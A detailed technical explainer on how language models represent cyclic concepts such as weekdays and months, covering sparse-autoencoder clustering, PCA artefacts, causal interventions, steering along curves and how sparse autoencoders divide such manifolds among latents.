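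The shape of a feature also affects whether SAEs tile it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of fixed radius. As predicted, the SAEs covered the circle with more and more latents, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, however, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs did not tile the shape. The radius of the weekday circle also varies, so SAEs may not tile it either.

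The weekday latents may cluster simply because text names seven separate days. The GPT-2 reconstructions bunch at seven corners with nothing between them, so an SAE could use one or two latents per day and not need to cover a continuous circle. Finding the cluster therefore does not confirm the argument.

Two clusters can span overlapping subspaces even when every direction in one has a similarity below T with every direction in the other. Engels and colleagues claim that this condition makes the subspaces nearly perpendicular, but the directions (0.95, 0.31), (0.95, −0.31) and (0, 1) are a counterexample when T = 0.5. The first two have a similarity of 0.81 and form one cluster. The third has similarities of 0.31 and −0.31 with them and forms its own cluster, yet it lies in the plane they span. The clustering is useful for finding candidate features, but it doesn't guarantee that each cluster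 isolates one feature.

### A test on artificial circles

Before applying the method to a language model, Engels and colleagues tested it on data whose structure they knew, starting with small SAEs trained on points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with two latents reconstructed the whole circle by using both on every point and adding a learned offset. An SAE for a language model could not tailor its offset to one feature this way, because it adds the same offset to every token. With ten latents, the offset was close to zero, only some latents were active on each point, and the directions spread around the circle, with no particular set of directions being the natural one.

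They then placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each data point from either circle with equal probability, and trained an SAE with 64 latents to reconstruct the points. Nearly every live latent lined up with one of the two planes. Spectral clustering, set to find two groups, separated the latents perfectly, and reconstructing from each group alone recovered the original circles almost exactly.

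The test is easy. The planes were perpendicular and the circles never appeared together, whereas a language model's features overlap and many are active on the same token. The ten-dimensional space also had more than enough dimensions for two planes, so there was no superposition. GPT-2 is also harder because nobody knows the right number of clusters.

### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used an existing SAE from layer 7 for GPT-2 small. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24 on more than a billion tokens, but they report clusters only from layer 8.

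| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Clear circles | weekdays, months, years of the twentieth century | weekdays, months |

The Mistral circles include words that name neither a day nor a month. "Weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. One would expect these positions from a continuous circle, but also from word statistics, since "winter" appears near the names of both months in text.

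Engels and colleagues varied the clustering threshold and found that the weekday latents in Mistral stayed together over a fairly wide range of intermediate values. Lower values merged everything into one giant cluster, and higher values left each latent alone. The number of neighbours each direction was linked to made little difference. The researchers could check this only because they already knew which cluster they wanted. For an unknown feature, it would be harder to tell a good threshold from a bad one.

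### Why the circle is in components 2 and 3

In most of these clusters, the circle appears in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks the intensity that makes the ring closer to a cone. A simple model is

r = ρ (h·u + cos θ·e₁ + sin θ·e₂)

where u, e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, θ is the angle for the day, ρ is the intensity, and h measures how much all the days have in common. Increasing ρ moves the point along u and also widens the circle. The points therefore lie on a cone with its tip at the origin, and a plot of components 2 and 3 looks straight down its axis.

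Whether u is the first principal component depends on h and on how much the intensity ρ varies. If the angles are evenly spread and independent of ρ, the variance along u is h²·Var(ρ), and the variance along any direction in the plane of the circle is half the average of ρ². For intensities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, u is the first component when h exceeds √2, or about 1.4. If h is smaller, meaning the days have less in common, the circle appears in components 1 and 2.

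The common part also affected which clusters the researchers looked at. In a comment on the Apollo Research post, one of the paper's authors explains that they plotted the 500 GPT-2 clusters with the highest average cosine similarity. This average is −0.17 for seven directions evenly spaced on a flat circle and 0.61 for seven on a cone with h = √2. The selection therefore favours cones, and would probably have left a flat circle in the half that wasn't plotted.

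### How the circles rank

Engels and colleagues picked out the three GPT-2 circles by eye before checking them against the indices. Among all 1,000 clusters, the weekdays rank 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th by the combined score. If the score were unrelated to what makes these clusters stand out, all three would land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries. Someone inspecting the clusters in order of score could have found all three after looking at 28 clusters instead of 500.

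The other 25 clusters in that group are harder to interpret than the calendar ones. Engels and colleagues plotted the highest-ranked of them and coloured each point by its current token and by the next token. All of the plots showed clear patterns by current token. The clusters for "such" and "B" also showed some grouping by next token, which they take as slight evidence that these points represent the model's predictions of the next token.

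The exact ranks shouldn't carry much weight, because they depend on the scoring method. When Engels and colleagues sorted the clusters separately by each index and scored them by the lower of their two positions, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. Averaging over planes also only crudely approximates the definition of irreducibility. A clean circle in components 2 and 3 can rank below a cluster that scores moderately well in all four planes, and a circle spread across components 2 and 4 would not appear face-on in any of them.

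### Why there were so few

Clustering found only three circles among about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and two among about 2,000 in Mistral. Engels and colleagues give four possible explanations: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many such features.

People may have failed to interpret some meaningful clusters. They recognise a circle of weekdays at once, but they would be much slower to recognise a shape in which each point's position depends on grammar or on the likely next word, particularly in a plot coloured by token. The high-ranking clusters for "such" and "B" could be examples.

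Features with more than two dimensions would also be easy to miss in flat projections. Bhalla and colleagues give a possible example from Llama-3.1-8B, where colours lie on a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as a second coordinate, so no single plane shows the whole arrangement. A reader of the Apollo Research post raised the opposite risk, that someone looking at a two-dimensional slice of a more complicated shape might mistake the shape for a circle.

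The clustering may be unreliable for several reasons. It cannot detect compact capture, only a biased half of the GPT-2 clusters was inspected, and the twentieth-century years it found in GPT-2 did not turn up in Mistral. The authors also tried grouping latents by how often they fire together, but found nothing interesting. They suggest combining this measure with cosine similarity in future, for example by linking two latents if either measure is high.

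Such features now seem less likely to be rare than they did in 2024. Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that varied one concept at a time and found smooth curves or surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B for age, temperature and colour, as well as weekdays. The comparison is imperfect because they used a different model and chose the concepts in advance, and a smooth curve in a PCA plot may not be an irreducible feature. But their results suggest that searching an SAE's dictionary can miss a good deal of structure that is easy to see once someone knows which concept to vary.

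## Testing whether a circle is real and whether the model uses it

PCA can miss a circle, but it can also produce arcs, waves and even closed loops from data that isn't periodic. A circle that does exist in the activations may still have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers therefore need controls to check that the circle is real, and they need to change the activation and see whether the model's answer changes.

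### Arcs and loops from data without a cycle

Take a random walk in a space of very many dimensions, where each point is the previous point plus a step in a random direction. The walk has a start and an end, and nothing in it repeats. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training*, proved that its principal components are nonetheless waves. If s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the position along the k-th component is proportional to

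cos(πks)

For a long walk, the kth component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A plot of the first two components is an arch, because cos(2πs) equals 2cos²(πs) − 1, which is a parabola in cos(πs). A plot of the second and third components crosses itself, and the middle two thirds of the walk form a closed loop.

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA also produces waves from smooth data and from shifted copies of a single pattern. Shifted copies could easily occur in an SAE. Suppose a hundred latents each fire on a different ten-year stretch of history. None of them is periodic, but the overlap between the latents active in two different years depends only on how far apart the years are. PCA turns a table of these overlaps into waves for the same reason that it does so with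 Karkada and colleagues' word associations. Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation does not expose the problem, presumably because the held-out data are just as smooth.

The circle for the years of the twentieth century is the most doubtful of the three GPT-2 circles, because a century has two ends. In these clusters the first component mostly tracks intensity, so any smooth ordering of the years could produce an arch in the second and third components, and a strongly bent arch looks much like a circle with a gap. For the weekdays, the distance between Sunday and Monday helps distinguish a ring from an arch. In a random walk of seven points, the first and last points are about four times as far apart in the plane of the arch as neighbouring points are on average. On a ring, they are no further apart than any other neighbours. Engels and colleagues describe the weekdays as clustering at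 the corners of a heptagon, which is a ring.

### Shuffled labels, held-out prompts and persistent loops

Seven days can sit around a ring in 360 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. Positions unrelated to the calendar would give the right order once in 360 tries, and for the months once in about 20 million. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the circles. But word statistics, or anything else that makes neighbouring days similar, would also put them in the right order, and a comparison with shuffled labels cannot rule out these explanations.

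Shuffling the days is a more useful test when a researcher fits a circle to the activations than when the circle appears without fitting. To fit a circle, the researcher finds the linear map that takes each activation as close as possible to its day's place on a ring. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen prompts, such a map can usually fit the days perfectly in any order. Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations to five principal components, but a linear map can still fit shuffled days well, because the seven days' average activations differ in at most six dimensions. If all five components distinguish the days, the map will recover on average 5/6, or 83%, of the variance of a ring whose order is completely shuffled.

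The same caution applies to a ring of months that Dalili and Mahdavi report in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They trained autoencoders whose units are blocks, or groups of decoder directions that switch on together. In GPT-2, they averaged one block's six coordinates for each month, then fitted a projection from these averages to points evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. Twelve months differ in at most eleven dimensions, so six coordinates would recover, on average, about 55% of a ring with the months in shuffled order.

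Testing a probe on held-out prompts shows whether it has only learned the wording of its training prompts. It doesn't rule out that the probe is flexible enough to impose a circle on the seven days, because the new prompts contain the same days. A harder test is to fit the probe on six of the days and check where it places the seventh.

Persistent homology, a method from topology, tests for a loop without using labels or choosing a plane. It connects every pair of points closer than a distance ε, fills in every triangle whose three sides are connected, and repeats this as ε grows. A loop appears when a chain of connected points closes around a hole, and disappears when triangles cover the hole. For seven points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at ε = 0.87, when neighbours connect, and lasts until ε = 1.95, when triangles first reach across the centre. A random walk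 in many dimensions has no loop at any ε if distances are measured in the full space, but the plot of its second and third components does contain one.

The lifetime of a loop also shows how much more circular data can look in a PCA plot than it is in the full space. Suppose seven unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with their neighbours on the ring, 0.2 at two steps and 0.1 at three. PCA plots them as a perfect heptagon, but the plane of that heptagon holds only 46% of their variance. In the full space they are nearly all the same distance apart, and the loop lasts only from ε = 1.18 to ε = 1.34, so it would be questionable to call this a circular feature. Persistent homology still couldn't distinguish seven discrete states around a ring from a sparse sample of a continuous circle, and it doesn't test whether the model uses either. Engels and colleagues relied on interventions instead.

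### Calendar arithmetic

If a model uses the weekday circle, moving its activation to another point on the circle should change its answer to a question about weekdays. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with each of the seven starting days and durations of one to seven days. This gives 49 prompts. A similar task with months ("Four months from January is") gives 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right name had the highest logit among the seven days or twelve months. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.)

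| | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

Llama and Mistral got only trivial accuracy when Engels and colleagues wrote the same kind of problem as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". The models do not seem to handle numbers in that form the way they handle weekdays and months.

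In the full list of answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one month too early. It failed on all seven questions about a duration of seven days, where the answer is the day in the prompt. Llama's weekday errors depended on the starting day. It answered only 3 of the 14 questions that start from Thursday or Friday correctly, and 9 of its 11 wrong answers to those questions were Tuesday. A mechanism that rotates a circle by slightly too little would explain Mistral's errors fairly well, but not Llama's.

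### Moving a day around the circle

The intervention starts with what Engels and colleagues call a circular probe. They number the days α = 0 to 6, record the activation x at the token for the starting day, and keep its top k = 5 principal components. If W is the matrix that extracts these components, the probe is the 2-by-5 matrix P that minimizes

Σ ‖P W x − circle(α)‖²

where the sum runs over the prompts and circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). For months, 12 replaces 7.

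To substitute another day α′, they start from the average activation x̄ over all the prompts and change it just enough for the probe to give the new day's position:

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − P W x̄)

The pseudoinverse P⁺ converts a change in the two circle coordinates into the smallest change in the five components that produces it. (The published formula subtracts x̄ itself, which cannot be right, because x̄ has thousands of coordinates and circle(α′) has two.) Everything outside the circle is set to its average for the task, which removes any other trace of the original day. The only information in x* that comes from running the model on the new day is what the probe learned about the circle as a whole.

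Engels and colleagues substituted each of the six other days in all 49 prompts, which makes 294 interventions, and did 1,584 for the months. They measured success by the average logit difference, which is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the substituted day. Negative values mean that the model now favours the new answer. They compared the circular intervention with three others:

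- replacing all five principal components with those from a prompt that names the new day, and leaving the rest unchanged;
- replacing the whole activation with the one from that prompt;
- replacing the whole activation with the average for the task.

In the early layers, the circular intervention was almost as effective as replacing the whole activation, particularly for weekdays. It was usually more effective than replacing the five components. Its effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token of the prompt. After that, changing the day at its original position has little effect.

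Two dimensions work better than the five that contain them, possibly because the circular intervention also sets the rest of the activation to its average. The five-component replacement leaves the rest unchanged, so other parts of the activation may still carry the original day. A fairer comparison would replace the five components and average out the rest as well. It would also help to add a baseline probe fitted to the days in a shuffled order. If that probe worked equally well, the experiment would show that a small subspace determines the day, but not that the calendar order matters.

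### Points on and off the ring

In another experiment on Mistral, Engels and colleagues set the layer 5 activation to points on, inside and outside the circle. They tested 100 angles at each radius from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and recorded which day had the highest logit. They conclude that the model treats the circle as a multi-dimensional representation in which the angle encodes the starting day.

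This result would be hard to explain if later layers recognized only activations close to one of the seven corners. But seven one-dimensional features could produce the same pattern. Suppose later layers compute the dot product of the activation with a separate direction for each day, and the largest value determines the answer. At radius r and angle θ, the value for a day at angle θᵢ is r cos(θ − θᵢ). Changing r multiplies all seven values by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest and the angle alone determines the answer. The experiment is therefore compatible with Gupta and colleagues' view that the weekdays are discrete states in a circular arrangement.

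Recording only the top answer also discards the most useful information. A continuous circle and seven discrete states lead to different predictions about points between two days. If the model had a special way of handling those points, the probabilities of all seven answers might reveal it, but a map of the top answer shows only where that answer changes.

### The plane found by the sparse autoencoder

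So far the circle has come from a probe fitted using the order of the days. Engels and colleagues also tried the plane they had found without supervision, by clustering decoder directions from the layer-8 SAE for Mistral. They projected activations from the weekday prompts into this plane, where the activations formed a clear circle, and then fitted a probe inside the plane. This probe is much less able to fit an arbitrary order. Seven days can differ in six dimensions and the plane has only two, so the probe would explain on average 33% of the variance of a shuffled ring, instead of 83%.

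| Probe | Logit difference at layer 8 | Same probe used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the prompts at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Fitted within the SAE's plane at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the ordinary probe does somewhat better than the SAE's plane. Its logit difference of −2.58 corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer over the original, compared with 7 to 1 for the SAE's plane. At layer 6, the ordinary probe has no useful effect, while the SAE's plane gives odds of about 10 to 1. A real feature should look similar in neighbouring layers, since each layer only adds to the residual stream.

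Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may be finding "more 'true' (or at least more robust)" features than the probe. The result is better evidence that the features are more robust than that they are more true. The SAE was trained on over a billion tokens of varied text, whereas the probe was trained on 49 versions of one sentence, and some of its five components probably track the duration or other details of the prompt. A probe trained on varied text might transfer just as well. The comparison also covers only one task in one model, with a plane from one layer. Still, it is the most direct evidence that clustering an SAE's dictionary can find a subspace the model uses, because the clustering had no access to the arithmetic task.

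### Early and late on the same day

To test whether the model could represent times between the seven weekdays on the ring, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day. They projected the layer-30 activations at the weekday token onto the plane of the first two principal components of the weekdays. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

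This is close to the test of continuity that Olah suggested. Moving each day's point towards the following day requires a different shift for each day, so the model must combine the time with the day in some way. If it only added a fixed "late" vector to each day's vector, all seven points would shift in the same direction across the plane.

But two discrete features could be active together. "Very late on Monday" might activate Monday strongly and Tuesday weakly, which would place the activation on the straight line between them instead of on the arc. The midpoint of that line is cos(π/7), or 0.90, of the circle's radius from the centre, compared with 1.00 for a point on a continuous circle. Noise could easily hide that 10% difference. For months, the difference would be only 3%.

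The choice of layer also limits the continuity test. The test uses layer 30 of 32, and in the arithmetic task the model has copied the starting day to the end of the prompt long before then. The test therefore examines a much later representation than the one the interventions changed, and no intervention tests whether Mistral uses the intermediate positions there. An informative experiment would substitute the representation of "very late on Monday" in an early layer and ask a question whose answer depends on the hour.

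### Averaging, narrow prompts and GPT-2

Setting the rest of the activation to its average tests whether the circle is sufficient. If the model still gives the new answer when the position in the plane is the only information about the day at that token, then the later layers can read the day from the plane. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest because models often have backup mechanisms, which could preserve the original day and interfere with the result.

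Because of the same choice, the experiment does not show how much the model relies on the circle in normal use. The model might usually get the day from elsewhere in the activation and use the circle only when everything else is uninformative. An activation that is average in every direction but two is also unlike anything the model would normally encounter. The intervention also does not meet the causal definition in Engels and colleagues' appendix, which leaves the rest of the original activation in place.

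The prompts are also narrow. Each task uses one sentence with two variable words, and Engels and colleagues ran the interventions on all 49 or 144 versions. Tiblias and colleagues found that the best-fitting shape for dates changes with the question, so a circle that matters for adding days might not matter for deciding whether a shop is open. The plane from the SAE came from general text, which partly addresses this objection, but Engels and colleagues tested it only on the weekday prompts.

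GPT-2 has the calendar circles but does no better than guessing on either task, so the presence of a circle is not evidence that a model can do calendar arithmetic with it. GPT-2 may lack the later machinery to add a duration to this representation. It might also use the circles for something else, such as predicting which words are likely to follow "December". Or the circles might be by-products of word statistics that no later layer uses as circles. The interventions covered only Mistral and Llama, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

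### Removing a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi came closer to measuring what a model relies on. They gave Mistral 7B prompts that repeat a sentence but stop before the second weekday, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", and measured the total probability it gave to all seven weekdays as the next word. They did the same with month names. They then removed one eight-dimensional subspace from the layer 8 activation at the first occurrence of the day or month.

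They chose the block whose activity best distinguished weekday or month names from other tokens, using text separate from the test prompts. For comparison, they removed the second-best block, the block for the other concept, and random subspaces of the same size.

| Subspace removed | Probability of a month name | Probability of a weekday name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Best block for the concept | 40.9% | 45.2% |
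| Second-best block | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part also had almost no effect, so the size of the change does not explain the drop. The model evidently relies on the selected subspace in ordinary sentences, but about half of the probability remains after the removal. Some of it could come from the wording, since "The class meets on" already suggests a weekday, and some from the rest of the activation.

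They also ran the experiment in reverse, replacing the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and adding a steering vector meant to make the model treat the noun like a month or a weekday. They built the vector from four sentence templates and tested it on twelve others. At twice the vector's normal strength, the probability of a month name rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of a weekday from 5.0% to 80.1%. No control vector raised either probability above 11.3% at that strength. The month vector also raised the probability of a month name in sentences written for weekdays, from 0.6% to 56.8%.

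But these results concern the category rather than the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi made the steering vector by averaging over the names, and averaging evenly around a ring cancels out the ring, leaving only what all the months have in common, the axis of the cone. Their measure adds up the probabilities of all the names, so it wouldn't change if the intervention turned every Monday into a Thursday. They do, however, report that moving Mistral's activations around the day and month circles changes its predictions, and that moving them along a similar curve for age makes "senior" more likely than "child". They illustrate these effects but give no figures comparable to those of Engels and colleagues.

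### Steering along a curve

Bhalla and colleagues computed the average activation for each weekday in Llama-3.1-8B and steered gradually from one average to another, for example from Wednesday's to Thursday's. The probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly along the way. The same happened when they steered along curves for other concepts and asked the model to name a colour from its numerical code or to describe a temperature in words. They conclude that the curves are functionally relevant and not just geometric artefacts.

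The smoothness is weaker evidence for a continuous circle than it seems, because two discrete features can also produce it. Suppose Wednesday and Thursday are separate features and the activation moves in a straight line from one to the other. If later layers respond roughly linearly, the difference between the two days' logits changes at a steady rate, which gives a smooth S-shaped change in probability. Bhalla and colleagues are also cautious about the word "manifold", calling it partly a convention and partly a hope.

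Days further apart provide a better test, because the straight line between them leaves the ring. On a circle of radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, a group at the interpretability company Goodfire that includes some of the same researchers, compared steering along the curve of the activations with steering in a straight line. They also treated the model's outputs as points on a second curve, to check whether a path through the activations produced a natural path through the outputs.

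Steering along the curve did so, while straight-line steering passed through regions that normal activations do not occupy and produced unnatural outputs. IPMU's *CD3 Hack Friday* (2026), a set of slides summarizing the work, describes probability moving steadily through neighbouring values along the curve but jumping between non-neighbouring values along the straight line, an effect labelled "teleportation".

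Seven separate features could also produce such jumps. If each day has its own direction and later layers can read the days independently, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday contains half of each and nothing of Tuesday or Wednesday, so a straight path would skip those two days. A curved path through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday would produce them because it passes through activations that the model already associates with those days. Curved steering is useful in practice, but its advantage over straight steering does not by itself show that the model represents the points between the days.

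Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse experiment is harder to explain in this way. They chose a path through the model's outputs and optimized changes to the activations to produce it. The resulting activations followed the same curve as the model's normal activations. If many unrelated changes could produce the same outputs, the optimization would be unlikely to settle on this one. They report this match for cyclic and sequential reasoning tasks in language models, for tasks where the model learns a graph from its prompt, and for a model that predicts video.

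The method also extends to concepts with no cycle. Modell (2026) developed a supervised probe that finds which functions of a concept a model represents linearly and which directions encode them. The probe found a curve for time in Llama 2-7b, and steering along it influenced the release years the model gave for famous songs, films and books.

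## How ordinary sparse autoencoders divide a curve among many latents

Steering along a curve treats the curve as one object, but an SAE's dictionary contains only individual directions. The number of directions needed to cover a circle depends mostly on how many latents can be active at once.

Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, N evenly spaced decoder directions in its plane, and an SAE that allows one active latent per point. Latent values can't be negative, so each latent can reproduce only the points on its own ray. The worst-placed points lie midway between two rays, at an angle of π/N from each, and their distance from the nearest ray is

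sin(π/N)

With seven directions, the worst error is 0.43, almost half the radius. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes 32 directions.

If two latents may be active, three directions are enough to reproduce the whole circle exactly, and more directions help only by reducing an L1 penalty. For points spread evenly around the circle, the average sum of the two latent values is

tan(π/N) / (π/N)

| Directions | Worst error with one active latent | Average sum of values with two active latents |
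|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.003 |

The sum cannot fall below 1, and going from three directions to seven removes almost nine tenths of the excess over 1. For features with more dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks, unless at least as many latents can be active together as the feature has dimensions.

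### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

Dalili and Mahdavi also show that, under an L1 penalty, adding directions can lower the loss even when the existing ones can reconstruct a feature perfectly. Suppose the dictionary has two perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the penalty λ is 0.2, and the point to reconstruct is (0.6, 0.8). The penalty shrinks both latent values by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0.7, which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). The total loss is 0.26, made up of 0.02 for the squared error and 0.24 for the penalty.

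The error points along the diagonal. If we add a third latent with direction (0.71, 0.71), a small increase in its value reduces the squared error at a rate of 0.28 per unit and increases the penalty at a rate of only 0.20. After readjusting all three values, the loss is 0.198. The new latent contributes most of the reconstruction and the (1, 0) latent switches off, so the set of active latents at this point differs from the set at a point near (1, 0).

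This proof applies to the best possible latent values, chosen separately for every point. A real encoder has to compute them with one linear map and a threshold, so it may not be able to reach that optimum. Dalili and Mahdavi also restrict the result to L1 and do not claim that it holds for TopK.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues study the general problem using a model they call an additive mixture of manifolds. It writes an activation as

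x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where the sum runs over the few manifolds present on a token, mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ places that position in the activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the usual sparse sum of one-dimensional features. Unlike Engels and colleagues' version of superposition, it does not require features to be independent when they are active together. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because they can prove things about it, and do not claim that language models satisfy it.

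The number of latents needed to reconstruct a manifold depends on its embedding dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has one coordinate, the angle, but an embedding dimension of two. In compact capture, a fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a small error. In tiling, different latents cover different regions. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" if the regions hardly overlap, and "dilution" if several latents cover each region and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

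A sparse autoencoder could represent a weekday ring on a cone in two ways. If the component shared by all the days is √2 times the radius of the ring, the cone fits exactly between three perpendicular directions, like an ice-cream cone pushed into the corner of a box. Three latents with those directions can then reproduce every day at every intensity, which is compact capture. Alternatively, seven latents could each point at one day. Clustering by cosine similarity would find only the seven, because neighbouring latents have a similarity of 0.87, while the three perpendicular latents have a similarity of 0. An L1 penalty would favour the seven, because the three latents' activations sum to 41% more than that of a single latent pointing straight at the day.

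An SAE can also use its decoder vectors as landmarks, or locations, and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of nearby ones. This works well for a single curve but not for a sum of several. If every activation combined a weekday with a month, the landmarks would have to cover 84 combinations, whereas an additive dictionary could use seven latents for days and twelve for months. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such landmarks cannot lie close to the weekday curve, because each one also contains a month. They therefore focus on SAEs that add directions.

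### What the recovery theorem assumes

Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture follows from low reconstruction error under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional flat space, and the dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly that space. No two directions in the dictionary may be too similar, in the sense that the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between any two of them satisfies

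μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, those k directions alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. The other latents are nearly perpendicular to these directions, so a code that used them in place of these directions would have a large error. The constant grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

These conditions are hard to meet. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a three-dimensional cone, and it applies to every pair of latents in the dictionary, including pairs from unrelated topics. Engels and colleagues clustered the Mistral dictionary by linking only directions with a similarity of at least 0.5, so that dictionary fails the condition for any manifold that spans more than one dimension. The theorem also assumes that the right k directions are already in the dictionary, so it does not show that training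 would find them.

The theorem's proof uses an idealized encoder that picks latents one at a time and may give them negative values. An ordinary SAE allows only non-negative values, so without an offset suited to the feature, it needs three directions in a circle's plane to cover a circle centred on the origin. At least two of any three directions in a plane have an absolute similarity of 0.5 or more. The SAE therefore cannot both cover such a circle and satisfy the theorem, though it could satisfy the theorem for a cone.

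### A benchmark with known manifolds

To see which arrangement training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, placed the 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, and generated two million training examples, each the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per example.

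Their main score measures how well a few latents can reconstruct one manifold's contribution. They pick the decoder direction that explains the most of that contribution, remove what it explains, and repeat until they have n latents. They then decode from those latents alone, using their original SAE activations, and compute the share of variance explained. A score near 1 when n equals the manifold's embedding dimension indicates compact capture.

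Whether the SAE captured a manifold with a compact group of latents depended on how many latents were active. With too few, single latents served several unrelated manifolds, and each manifold was split between groups. Compact groups appeared at an intermediate number. With too many, redundant latents fired on every point and diluted the capture.

The best number of active latents is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that the score peaks near four, but the groups are clearest in the statistics of which latents fire together when about 8 to 16 are active. The higher range fits their definition better because the manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6. Capturing all four manifolds in an example therefore takes about ten active latents, while four active latents allow only one per manifold.

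The benchmark is also easier than a language model in some respects. The embedding dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126, so the space has room for all of them at right angles to one another, although their random placement makes them overlap. Rescaling every manifold to the same average size made the six circles identical apart from their subspaces. Each circle has a fixed radius, unlike the weekday ring.

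One of the measurements could also miss shattering. Bhalla and colleagues count a latent as supporting a manifold only if it fires on at least 10% of the manifold's points. If twenty latents divided a circle equally without overlap, each would fire on 5% of the points, and the count would be zero.

### Dilution in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B using 500 million tokens of text. They compared L1, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Of the 25 SAEs they list, they kept the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance and tested them on activations from prompts about nine concepts. The prompts included 420 combinations of a clock time and a weekday, 150 temperatures and about 900 colours.

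None of the SAE types showed compact capture on average. The share of variance explained rose with the number of latents and levelled off only when the group was much larger than the manifold's embedding dimension. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping stretches of a concept, and the reconstructions approximated each curve piece by piece. Year latents followed the last digit or the decade. Goodfire's blog post about the same work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes a temperature latent for cold weather that fires at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat that fires at the other.

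Mistral 7B also seems to divide the months among many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents of an ordinary SAE for their responses to month names. The twelve that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names. If each month had its own latent, twelve latents would account for nearly all of it.

The Llama result is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so some manifolds may still be captured compactly. It also depends on how one counts the embedding dimension. The curves ripple through further dimensions, and seven points in general position span six dimensions even if most of their variance lies in two. Six weekday latents might therefore seem redundant if the weekdays are treated as a flat ring in two dimensions, but not if all six dimensions are counted.

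A more basic objection applies to weekdays. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the model has seven discrete states, an SAE with one latent per day has found the correct units rather than broken up a circle. The objection is weaker for temperature and colour, where the prompts cover many finely graded values. In those cases, several overlapping latents per value would need an explanation that does not depend on discrete states.

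An SAE's type affects where it divides a manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured points near the weekday ring by their most active latent, TopK SAEs separated the regions by angle, while L1 SAEs separated them with straight boundaries. This agrees with *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which argues that every SAE design has built-in assumptions about the shape of concepts, and that no design suits all concepts.

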